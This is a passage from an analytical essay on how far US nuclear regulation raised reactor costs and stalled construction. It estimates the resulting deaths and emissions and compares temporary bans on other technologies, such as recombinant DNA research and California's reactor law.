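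The researchers then used engineering knowledge, patents and surveys of workers to assign each change to a cause. They attributed about 30% of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff, including NRC inspectors, interfering with work on the site, and about another 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from declining performance that no rule had directly required.

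This 30% is not a reliable estimate for the whole slowdown. The containment building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, and the estimate leaves out indirect costs, which would include much of the paperwork. Four fifths of the building's cost increase came after 1987, largely because Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. That redesign was partly meant to make the plant safer, so the 30% covers only the most direct effect of regulation. However, safety rules probably affect a containment building more than they affect a turbine hall.

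Falling labour productivity connects the accident to higher construction costs. Over the study period, American builders in general became about 14% less productive at installing materials, but productivity at nuclear sites fell five to six times as fast. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the NRC's response to the accident contributed. Yet researchers who interviewed workers found that crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. Poor management can cause all of these problems, and so can new rules that make existing drawings unusable.

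Lovering and colleagues report that plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much, and Eash-Gates and colleagues report that most of the money went to engineering and supervision. Both can be right. If the NRC requires stronger pipe supports in a half-built plant, engineers redraw the supports, supervisors stay another month, and a crew waits before tearing out finished work. An accountant would record all of this as indirect costs and low productivity, with no entry for regulation. But many builders started with only a tenth of the design complete, and they would have had similar entries under any rules.

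### Who caused the overruns

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the same 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987 to divide the blame among the parties to a project. The well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest, the typical project cost $1.31 billion more. The paper attributes 40.6% of that overrun to the design and management team, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers, and it attributes only 13% of the delay to the regulator.

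The researchers estimate that the regulator added about $290 million to the cost of a typical plant. But the well-run plant used for comparison also had to satisfy the NRC, so the estimate leaves out any costs the rules imposed on every builder. The division of the extra cost among the parties also depends heavily on assumptions. The researchers assumed that rework caused by incomplete designs was the regulator's fault, and they calculated the amount of that rework from what the other parties' assumed competence left unexplained. When they rated the subcontractors as somewhat less skilled, the subcontractors' share rose to 38.2%.

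Builders working under the same rules also got very different results. Utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, according to the Energy Information Administration's 1986 study, though they may have been more capable companies to begin with. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the research by Lovering and colleagues, cites St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The utility still finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive American plants of that generation cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

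### Costs in France, South Korea and China

A country with strict safety rules and cheap reactors would show that strict rules alone don't make reactors expensive. France comes closest to a test. Its state utility, EDF, built 34 reactors of one series and then 20 of a larger one. According to Pielke, reactors in the first series typically took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs rose only modestly until EDF moved to a more complicated design. Koomey and colleagues object that the official French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including it would raise the total overnight cost from €73 billion to €83 billion, too small an increase to make France's cost record resemble the American one.

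South Korea did better still. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, and a pair begun in 1997 cost $1,690. Reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost slightly more than that pair. South Korea settled on a standard design in the 1980s, and one state-owned company built it repeatedly. But the company reported these costs itself, and nobody independent has audited them. A 2012 scandal over the certification of reactor parts also raises the question of whether South Korea's quality checks were as strict as American ones.

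In China, the cost fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt at a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest reactors, according to a 2025 study that Pielke cites. The study found that the share of Chinese-made parts was the best predictor of a plant's cost, because those parts cost about half as much as imports.

Comparing similar reactors helps separate the effect of safety rules on cost from the effect of local prices. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, modelled the same European reactor at Hinkley Point in Britain and at Taishan in China. The British plant cost far more, largely because labour and materials were more expensive. Heikkilä also compared two South Korean designs, one of them adapted for Europe. The adapted design cost more per unit of power, and much of the difference came from a second containment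 wall and a device for catching a melted core, both added to meet European requirements. So safety rules can add substantially to a plant's cost even when they don't change during construction.

None of these comparisons measures how strict each regulator was, and Koomey and colleagues point out that costs also rose in West Germany, Canada and India. But France and South Korea show that a country can regulate reactors without costs growing as they did in the United States, at least when one builder repeats one design. In the United States, dozens of utilities bought different designs from four manufacturers, so a new requirement created a separate engineering problem at almost every site. Repeating a design did not guarantee stable costs, however, as Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most repeated American reactor designs.

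### Why building did not resume

In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". A 1978 law had opened electricity generation to competition from independent companies, and their output rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Utilities had usually passed most of the cost of an overrun on to customers, even for abandoned plants, but where independent companies compete, investors bear that cost.

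The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* explains that no reactor construction began in the United States between 1977 and 2013 largely because gas plants looked cheaper and earlier nuclear projects had often run late. The association represents the nuclear industry, yet it does not name regulation as the main cause.

In his second instalment, Pielke puts more blame on regulation. He lists seven federal policies that burden reactors more than gas plants, including the NRC's fees, environmental reviews, quality rules and the power to demand changes during construction. He adds that sixteen states have restricted new reactors since the 1970s. He thinks the seven federal policies help explain why the two new reactors at Vogtle cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, including interest, while a gas plant cost $898 per kilowatt in 2023.

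Some of Pielke's items are weak. One is the law that sets up insurance for reactor accidents, but Congress passed it because private insurers refused to cover the risk, and Pielke accepts that no utility would have built a reactor without it. Another is the requirement that owners save for dismantling a radioactive plant, which somebody would have to pay for anyway. He also estimates that each extra year of review before construction adds $700 million to a $10 billion project. That is a year's interest at 7% on the full $10 billion, but a company that has not started building has borrowed only a small part of that sum.

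His best figure comes from a 2010 study by NRC staff. It found that quality assurance rules, under which builders must document every weld and cable, add 15–25% to construction costs compared with a risk-based approach. The official estimate for a new large reactor is $7,821 per kilowatt before interest. If the owner recovers this over 40 years at 7% a year, and the reactor runs 92% of the time, construction alone costs roughly $73 per megawatt-hour. Removing a 25% quality assurance premium would lower that to $58. On the same assumptions, a gas plant costs about $8 per megawatt-hour to build and $3 to $4 for upkeep, plus $13 for fuel at the average price in 2020 or $44 at the average price in 2022. The total is at most $56, which is still less than the cost of building the reactor, though this ignores the harm done by burning gas.

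But part of today's high cost may be a delayed effect of the earlier slowdown. Vogtle's builders had to train about 30,000 workers with no nuclear experience, and at times between 40% and 80% of components failed their tests. The second of the two reactors cost less than the first. If regulation helped stop construction in the 1980s, it also helped destroy the skills that would have made later plants cheaper.

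### How far regulation was responsible

In the four years before the 1979 accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 38, so the claim about 1979 is wrong about new orders. Utilities would probably have ordered few or none in the early 1980s even under the old rules, because they already had too much capacity. Regulation earlier in the 1970s contributed to the drop in orders by making reactors slower to build and their costs harder to predict, but slower growth in electricity demand mattered more.

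Regulation was much more to blame at the plants already under construction. No study has measured its share of the cost increase for a whole plant. The nearest estimates are 22% of the cost gap between a typical project and a good one, 30% of the increase for a single building, and perhaps half if the whole yearly increase in the 1986 study came from rules. A reasonable guess is between a quarter and a half. The accident made the problem worse by bringing so many changes to half-built plants at once. But Koomey and Hultman argue that some tightening was justified after the country's worst reactor accident to that point, and a gauge that shows whether a valve is open was surely worth its price. Only the cost of the unjustified rules counts as a cost of ossification.

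Cheap gas and flat demand do more than licensing to explain why building did not resume. Utilities applied for the NRC's combined licences when gas was expensive, but its price fell sharply after 2008. They never finished twelve reactors that the NRC had approved, so a lack of permission did not stop those projects. The rules still made every reactor a utility considered more expensive, so gas could undercut nuclear power at a higher price than it otherwise could have.

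## What the nuclear slowdown cost in emissions and deaths

When American utilities did not build a reactor, they usually burned coal or gas instead, and the pollution killed people. Researchers estimate those deaths in four steps. They work out how many reactors are missing, which fuels supplied the electricity instead, how much pollution those fuels gave off, and how many people it killed. If G is the missing electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh), the total is

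deaths = G × Σ sᵢdᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of G that fuel i supplied and dᵢ is the number of deaths that fuel causes per TWh. The same formula gives emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) if dᵢ stands for tonnes per TWh.

### One reactor

A one-gigawatt reactor running at 90% of full output produces about 7.9 TWh a year. Coal plants emit about 1.05 million tonnes of CO2 per TWh, so replacing the reactor with coal adds roughly 8 million tonnes a year. Coal also causes about 25 deaths per TWh, mostly through air pollution, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020). That makes about 190 deaths a year. Nobody can identify the victims, because fine particles make common heart and lung diseases more frequent without leaving signs that distinguish the cases they cause.

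The result depends heavily on what replaces the reactor:

| Replacement for one reactor | CO2 per year (million tonnes) | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 8.3 | 190 |
| Coal, with filters that remove 80% of the harmful pollution | 8.3 | 40 |
| Half coal, half gas | 5.9 | 110 |
| Gas | 3.5 | 24 |

Filters barely change a coal plant's CO2 emissions, so a country can prevent most of the deaths from coal without helping the climate. The number of deaths a reactor prevents also depends on how much it runs. American reactors ran at only about 60% of capacity until 1985, and at that rate one reactor would have prevented about 130 deaths a year.

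The figure of 25 deaths comes from a 2007 study of European power stations. Our World in Data suspects that the worldwide average is four to nine times higher, because many countries have dirtier plants closer to cities and because newer research finds that particles do more harm. At those rates, one reactor would prevent about 730 to 1,770 deaths a year. The European rate looks more plausible for American plants in 2005. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants that year would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. The European rate, at 190 deaths per reactor, already gives a total of about 20,000.

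### Two hundred missing reactors

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that the world's existing reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009. Peter Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, estimated that if construction had kept up its early pace, nuclear power would have prevented up to a further 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions worldwide by 2015.

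For the United States, Poberejsky and Gex use a method called synthetic control. They build an imaginary United States as a weighted average of other countries:

Ŷ(t) = Σ wⱼYⱼ(t)

Here Yⱼ(t) is the number of reactors in country j in year t. The weights wⱼ are chosen so that the weighted average follows the real American figures as closely as possible up to 1979, and any gap that opens afterwards is attributed to Three Mile Island. In 1980 the weighted average was 116 reactors, and the United States had 119. By 2020 the average was 284 and the United States had 96, a shortfall of 188, or about 200.

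If those extra reactors had been of ordinary size, American nuclear capacity would have reached about 200 gigawatts in 2020, twice the actual figure. On this assumption, Poberejsky and Gex calculate that the country would have avoided 30.7 billion tonnes of CO2 and 1.23 million deaths between 1979 and 2020. Their headline totals are much larger, about 55 billion tonnes and 2.3 million deaths, because they also assume that reactors would have grown to about 4,000 megawatts each, compared with about 1,250 for new ones today. With reactors that powerful, nuclear plants would have supplied 94% of American electricity, and utilities would have stopped burning coal by 2002 and gas by 2010.

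Poberejsky and Gex use patent statistics to estimate how much larger reactors would have been without the accident. Patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year worldwide before the accident to around 30 in 1980. In the yearly data, each additional such patent was associated with reactors about 7 megawatts larger. Poberejsky and Gex estimate how many patents inventors would have obtained without the accident, then convert the difference from the actual number into megawatts.

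This is weak evidence. Patent offices file inventions for nuclear reactors and for nuclear power plants under other headings, and neither patent count had a detectable relation to reactor size. The heading with by far the strongest relation covers inventions such as batteries powered by decaying isotopes. Reactor size and the number of patents in this group both rose until the late 1970s and then stopped rising, and two series with that shape will correlate even if neither affects the other. Poberejsky and Gex themselves call the causal effect "incredibly difficult to model or estimate". Reactors also stopped getting larger in France and Japan, even though both countries kept building them.

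A grid that is 94% nuclear would also be difficult to operate. About 450 gigawatts of reactors would have to run near full power all year to produce that much electricity, but people use far less on a mild spring night than on a hot afternoon. Even France has kept its nuclear share below about 80%. Grid operators would also need enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of a 4,000-megawatt unit.

The total without larger reactors, 1.23 million deaths, is therefore more useful, though it is probably also too high. Poberejsky and Gex assume 40 deaths per million tonnes of CO2, whatever the fuel. They derive this rate from a government estimate for a proposed power plant rule, apparently by assuming that the rule would save 1,300 lives a year for nineteen years. But CO2 is only a proxy for the particles that kill people, and the ratio of particles to CO2 varies by fuel. Their rate implies 42 deaths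 per TWh for coal and 18 for gas, compared with 25 and 3 in the European figures. If the avoided 30.7 billion tonnes all came from coal, the European rate would give about 720,000 deaths. American coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s than later, so the true rate for coal in those years may lie between 25 and 42 deaths per TWh.

Poberejsky and Gex also assume that each new reactor would have replaced the fuel with the highest CO2 emissions, first oil, then coal. But utilities close whichever plants cost them the most to keep open. In the 2000s, new reactors might well have replaced the gas plants utilities were then building.

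The least secure part of the estimate is the number of reactors the United States would otherwise have built. Poberejsky and Gex left out Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries had also cut back on nuclear power, which they feared would distort the comparison. But an average of countries that kept building will imply that the United States would have kept building too. The imaginary country they built from that average adds 83 reactors in the 1980s, although American utilities had built up a large surplus of capacity in the 1970s. They argue that demand cannot explain the halt because 94 reactors were still under construction in 1979, but utilities had ordered most of those before orders collapsed in 1975.

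### Chernobyl and 318 million life years

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, date the break to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. They count the reactors operating each year in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, the average country's yearly increase fell by 0.301 reactors. Over 38 years this adds up to

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

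Almost all of the decline occurred in democracies. Its estimated size depends a good deal on the statistical model. Controlling for national income raises the drop to 0.683 a year, which would imply about 880 missing reactors, but Makarin and colleagues used the smallest of their three estimates.

They then compared satellite measurements of haze over cities before and after a nuclear plant opened nearby. They found that haze fell by about a fifth, excluding China, where it fell most. They converted this drop into fine particles and then into life expectancy, and concluded that each additional plant saves 816,058 years of life. For the 389 missing plants worldwide, that comes to about 318 million life years lost, including 141 million from the 173 plants missing in the United States.

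Makarin and colleagues write that the total "should not be interpreted literally", but others have taken it that way. In *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*, the investment writer Joachim Klement divided the 318 million lost years of life by a lifespan of 80 years. But air pollution mostly kills older people, and by a common rule of thumb each death represents about ten lost years of life. At that rate, the American share alone would mean 14 million deaths. Even using a high death rate, Poberejsky and Gex attribute only 3.5 million deaths to all the electricity the United States generated between 1979 and 2020.

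The one-reactor calculation shows where the excess comes from. A reactor that replaces coal for 40 years prevents about 7,700 deaths, or 77,000 life years at ten years each. The figure of 816,058 is more than ten times as large, for several reasons:

- Makarin and colleagues measured the effect of a whole plant, and American plants have 1.7 reactors on average.
- The index they used to convert pollution into life expectancy assumes that people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, perhaps 75 years instead of 40.
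- The satellite data begin in 2001, and many of the plants that opened after that were in crowded countries with dirty coal, where each TWh from coal kills more people.

The first two points raise the figure from 77,000 to about 250,000. The third could account for the remaining factor of three, but the haze estimate may also be too high. Our World in Data cites an estimate that generating electricity causes only 12% of all deaths from air pollution, so it would be surprising if one nuclear plant removed a fifth of a city's haze. Few new nuclear sites opened outside China in those years, and other changes near them could also have cleaned the air.

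The worldwide total contains two further errors. Makarin and colleagues multiply the benefit per plant by the number of reactors rather than plants, and they count a full lifetime of lost benefit for each missing reactor, although the average one would have run for only about 19 years by now. Correcting both errors reduces the total from 318 million life years to about 47 million. The American share would be about 21 million life years, or 2 million deaths, still nearly three times the 720,000 deaths that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to the missing reactors.

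### Why the two papers disagree about the date

When utilities stop ordering reactors, the number in operation levels off about ten years later. The last reactors that American utilities ordered before orders collapsed in 1975 came into service in the late 1980s and the 1990s, so the number in operation would have levelled off soon after 1986 even without the Chernobyl accident. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a summary of the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says that Chernobyl stopped nuclear plant construction in the United States, but the drop in orders had largely determined that outcome long before.

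Both papers extend an earlier trend, so they arrive at similar numbers of missing American reactors, 188 and 173. These are largely the same reactors, so adding the two death tolls together would count many of the same deaths twice. Nor can Chernobyl and the NRC's response to Three Mile Island each have caused the whole loss.

The political evidence in Makarin and colleagues' paper is more useful than their date, because it bears on who keeps a restriction in place. They identified 381 fossil-fuel companies that donated to American political campaigns. In the election cycle after Chernobyl, these companies' donations rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Before the accident, members of Congress did not vote for nuclear power less often when they received more fossil-fuel money. Afterwards they did, mainly in close votes.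 Companies may have given to members who were already turning against nuclear power, but this is less likely to explain all of the change because the comparison follows the same members over time.

Makarin and colleagues also examined the three largest daily newspapers in each state for the six months before and after Chernobyl. Papers that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles after it. The companies did not buy more advertising, so editors may have been protecting income they already had. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to give more speeches against nuclear power, while members sponsored by other unions did not. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that the slowdown was sharper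 in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. An accident can therefore lead people with no particular interest in safety to defend a restriction.

### Places where reactors shut down

Closures of working reactors give firmer evidence than hypothetical fleets that were never built, because researchers can see which plants replaced the lost power. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the case most closely tied to the NRC. NRC inspectors recorded 652 violations at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984. In 1985 the Authority shut down all three reactors there and both at Sequoyah, which stayed closed until 1988.

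Coal plants in the region replaced the lost electricity almost exactly. Severnini compared counties where coal plants burned much more with counties where they burned about the same, over the eighteen months before and after the shutdown. In the most polluted counties, newborns weighed about 134 grams less, a drop of 5.4%. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reports that earlier research links reductions of that size to illness and to lower income in later life. Severnini found no significant effect where the air stayed below 50 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, at a time when the legal limit was 75.

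A drought had also reduced the region's hydroelectric output, so the coal plants might have run harder even without the shutdown. The shutdown may also have been right, since an outside reviewer had warned before the Authority closed Sequoyah that operators might be unable to shut the reactors down safely in an accident. Severnini shows that a safety measure can harm people elsewhere, but such harm does not mean the measure was stricter than the danger warranted.

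Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors in the six years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a model on hourly records to predict how every power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the country lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, of which hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh, imports 10.2 TWh and gas 8.3 TWh. They also estimated that German plants emitted an extra 36.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year and that pollution from the plants killed more than 1,100 additional people annually.

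That is about 21 deaths per lost TWh, or roughly 160 a year for a one-gigawatt reactor, close to the 190 in the simple calculation. The German figure covers a mix of fuels and leaves out pollution from the foreign plants that supplied the imports. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates that the whole phase-out caused 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of CO2 up to March 2026. It assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, but hard coal accounts for little more than half in Jarvis and colleagues' hourly data.

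Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2021) found that households used less power when prices rose, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. Poberejsky and Gex quote the study's estimate of about 4,500 deaths between 2011 and 2014. The evacuation around Fukushima led to about 2,300 deaths, and United Nations scientists expect no discernible health effects from radiation among residents.

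This finding may not apply to reactors that utilities never built. Japan's reactors were already built and could produce cheap power, whereas an American utility would have had to recover billions of dollars in construction costs from its customers. Building more reactors could therefore have raised electricity bills and led people to heat their homes less.

### The accidents that did not happen

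Fewer reactors also mean fewer chances of an accident. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have suffered three major meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. An international team of scientists concluded that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from Chernobyl's radiation, according to the World Health Organization's *Chernobyl* (2005). If all three accidents had been that deadly, each reactor would cause

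(3 / 20,000) × 4,000 = 0.6 deaths a year

compared with 190 from coal or 24 from gas. Some estimates of Chernobyl's final toll run as high as 60,000, which would raise the figure to 9. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026), in *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, compare the accident directly with a Soviet coal plant producing the same electricity until 2023, and find that the coal plant would have killed far more people. They work with an institute that promotes nuclear power, but the simple calculation points the same way.

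Accidents also cost money. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost about $166 billion in today's terms. Three accidents of that size in 20,000 reactor-years would cost about $25 million per reactor per year. Jarvis and colleagues value a tonne of CO2 at $50 and a life at $7.9 million. At those values, the coal that replaces one reactor does about $1.9 billion of damage a year. They conclude that Germany's reactor closures cost far more than even the largest estimates of what the country saved on accidents and waste. In the version they published in 2022, they lowered their estimate of the cost from $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but reached the same conclusion.

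The accident record comes from reactors that operated under strict rules, at least in the West. A country that built 200 more reactors under looser rules might have had more accidents per reactor. That rate would have to rise about 40-fold for the expected deaths to match even those from gas. The slowdown also made the remaining fleet older. Makarin and colleagues estimate that it raised the age of reactors in democracies by almost four years relative to those elsewhere. Older reactors have more incidents, and engineers calculate that newer designs are much less likely to suffer core damage.

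### What can be charged to regulation

Nearly all of these deaths resulted from using less nuclear power, but the NRC's rules caused only some of them. Slow growth in demand and, later, cheap gas explain most of the missing 200 reactors better than licensing does. The reactors already under construction in 1979 are the best place to look for deaths that the rules caused. According to Poberejsky and Gex, utilities finished 52 of the 94 and cancelled 42.

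The 52 reactors came into service late. If each had a capacity of one gigawatt and ran at 60% of it, which was typical at the time, each year of delay across the group would have caused about 6,700 deaths, assuming that coal filled the gap. This would have been true even if utilities had surplus capacity, because a finished reactor is cheap to run and they would have used it to burn less coal.

If regulation caused a quarter to a half of the 42 cancellations, the same as its share of the cost increase at plants under construction, it stopped roughly 10 to 21 reactors. If each had replaced coal for 30 years at 90% output, they would have prevented between 60,000 and 120,000 deaths and between 2.6 and 5.2 billion tonnes of CO2. These figures are rough because regulation's share of the cancellations may differ from its share of the cost increase. The total would be lower because some of the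 replacement power would have come from gas, and because some of the new rules were worth having. The estimate also leaves out reactors that utilities might have ordered later if the rules had kept construction cheaper, which nobody has a good way to count.

Even 120,000 deaths is only about a tenth of the 1.23 million that Poberejsky and Gex calculate without larger reactors, and about a twentieth of their headline total. It is still a very large toll for rules that responded to an accident with no detectable deaths from radiation. A regulator would learn most from comparing it with the number of deaths the same rules prevented, but no study has estimated that number.

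Weak rules for coal are also partly to blame. On Jarvis and colleagues' values, electricity from coal does about $246 of damage per megawatt-hour, more than three times the $73 per megawatt-hour that it costs to build a large reactor today. Gas does about $46 of damage, which brings its full cost to between about $70 and $102, roughly level with a reactor's once the reactor's fuel and staff are included. American utilities never had to pay for most of this damage. If they had, many would have had a reason to finish their reactors under the NRC's rules. Stricter limits on smoke would also have saved most of the same lives without any new reactors.

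## Temporary bans that ended and temporary bans that stayed

Governments and scientists have paused several technologies besides nuclear power. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divides such moratoria into those that end quickly and those that governments later write into law as indefinite bans. He lists three that ended quickly: a 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, a 2014 pause on research that could make viruses more dangerous, and the FDA's 2013 partial ban on genetic screening. He says the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests became an indefinite ban, as did many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit.

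Some of these examples fit the division badly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons late in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The nuclear powers then carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. The three countries signed the treaty against tests above ground in 1963, after the moratorium had collapsed. The FDA's 2013 ban ordered one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports that the agency had not cleared, so it was closer to licensing enforcement than to a moratorium. Congress uses a clause in a yearly budget law to forbid the FDA to consider applications involving gene-edited embryos. The ban lapses within a year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it since 2015.

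The table compares eight restrictions, and counts the 1974 DNA moratorium separately from the rules that replaced it.

| Restriction | End date or exit condition | Could it be met? | Who wanted to keep it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | An international conference | Yes, by holding one | Some worried scientists | 7 months | A vote at the conference |
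| American recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | None, but open to amendment | Research could justify relaxing them | Some scientists and legislators | About 2½ years before the first major relaxation | Laboratory evidence; milder rules remained |
| American pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new review policy | Yes, by officials | Scientists worried about laboratory leaks | 3 years 2 months | The new policy; another pause began in 2025 |
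| German reactor moratorium, 2011 | Three months | Yes, by waiting | Anti-nuclear voters and parties | 3 months | A law closing every reactor |
| California reactor law, 1976 | A federally approved way to dispose of waste | Only by the federal government | Environmental groups | 50 years so far | Still in force |
| Commercial whaling moratorium, in force from 1986 | A review by 1990 | Yes, but lifting it takes a three-quarters vote | Conservationists and most member governments | 40 years so far | Still in force |
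| Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, 2005 | Five years | Yes, by waiting | Farmers who sell food as unmodified | 21 years so far | Renewed to 2030 |
| American ban on overland supersonic flight, 1973 | None | No condition to meet | People under the flight paths | 53 years so far | Repeal proposed in 2026 |

The recombinant DNA rules and California's reactor law date from the same year, and both followed fears of hazards that nobody could measure well. Researchers could produce the evidence needed to relax the DNA rules, but California's condition for allowing new reactors depended on a federal decision.

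### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that if the virus's genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, they might give people cancer. Berg could not rule this out and put the work aside.

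Other laboratories went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

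In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Fredrickson (1991) describes the meeting in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Later in 1975 he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research. On the second day James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Little had, because the moratorium had stopped the experiments that might have provided new evidence. On the last morning, a large majority nevertheless agreed that "the pause is over", provided that work resumed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement.

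So the moratorium ended on time without anyone having shown that the research was safe. The scientists replaced it with restrictions that varied with the suspected hazard, and the NIH issued these as detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to laboratories where people worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

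The scheme put the tightest restrictions on the experiments that could show whether the hazards were real, a serious flaw that some participants at Asilomar had already seen. In his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". But they did not stop research altogether. Scientists learned from the work that remained legal, and a determined laboratory could still run a feared experiment under strict containment. The NIH's own researchers did this when they put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

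Existing knowledge also helped. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Some of the calculations behind this conclusion had been available at Asilomar, but the participants had been too rushed to absorb them.

The NIH still took until the end of 1978 to relax the rules substantially. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee for the research, thinks the strictness of the first guidelines did less harm than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. Without one, he writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, proposals to change the guidelines looked like attempts to break them. The National Library of Medicine says the guidelines did provide for amendments. Both accounts can be right, because a rule can permit amendments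 without specifying what evidence would justify one or how quickly anyone must consider it. Politics also slowed the NIH, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the research and seemed ready to create a new agency. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first people to call for caution, was complaining that the committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

After that the rules loosened quickly. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people had come to think the early estimates of risk were exaggerated, and that successive changes to the guidelines reflected this. By about 1982 the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions. Walters estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He was part of the system he is judging, but the rapid growth of genetic engineering in the 1980s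 makes his estimate plausible.

The people who wanted looser rules were well placed to get them. Biologists were still working in the field, whereas reactor builders had left theirs, and biologists sat on the committee that advised the NIH. The NIH wanted results from the research it funded, and it could change its guidelines without an act of Congress. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had worried about the proposed restrictions "crystallizing into legislation", but Congress never passed any of the bills.

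The committee proved harder to remove than the restrictions. In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar proposed to abolish it and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the guidelines further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public. It then took on the review of gene therapy in people, and when a later NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish it in 1996, the American Society for Microbiology was among the objectors. The guidelines also outlived the original fears. The National Institutes of Health's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (2002) were to remain in effect "until further notice". By then they imposed little on most laboratories, so their survival is poor evidence of ossification, since an agency can bring R close to R*(D) even if it keeps a committee and a rulebook for decades.

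### California's reactor law

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left in used fuel. A related provision requires federal approval of technology for reprocessing the fuel. That June, voters rejected a harsher initiative by about two to one, so the legislature's version looked like the moderate choice.

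The utility PG&E challenged California's ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but a state may decide that a power plant is a bad investment. Without a disposal site, nobody could estimate what a reactor's waste would eventually cost. The ban's legal purpose is therefore to protect the public from that unknown cost, and evidence that reactors had become less likely to melt down would not meet the condition for lifting it.

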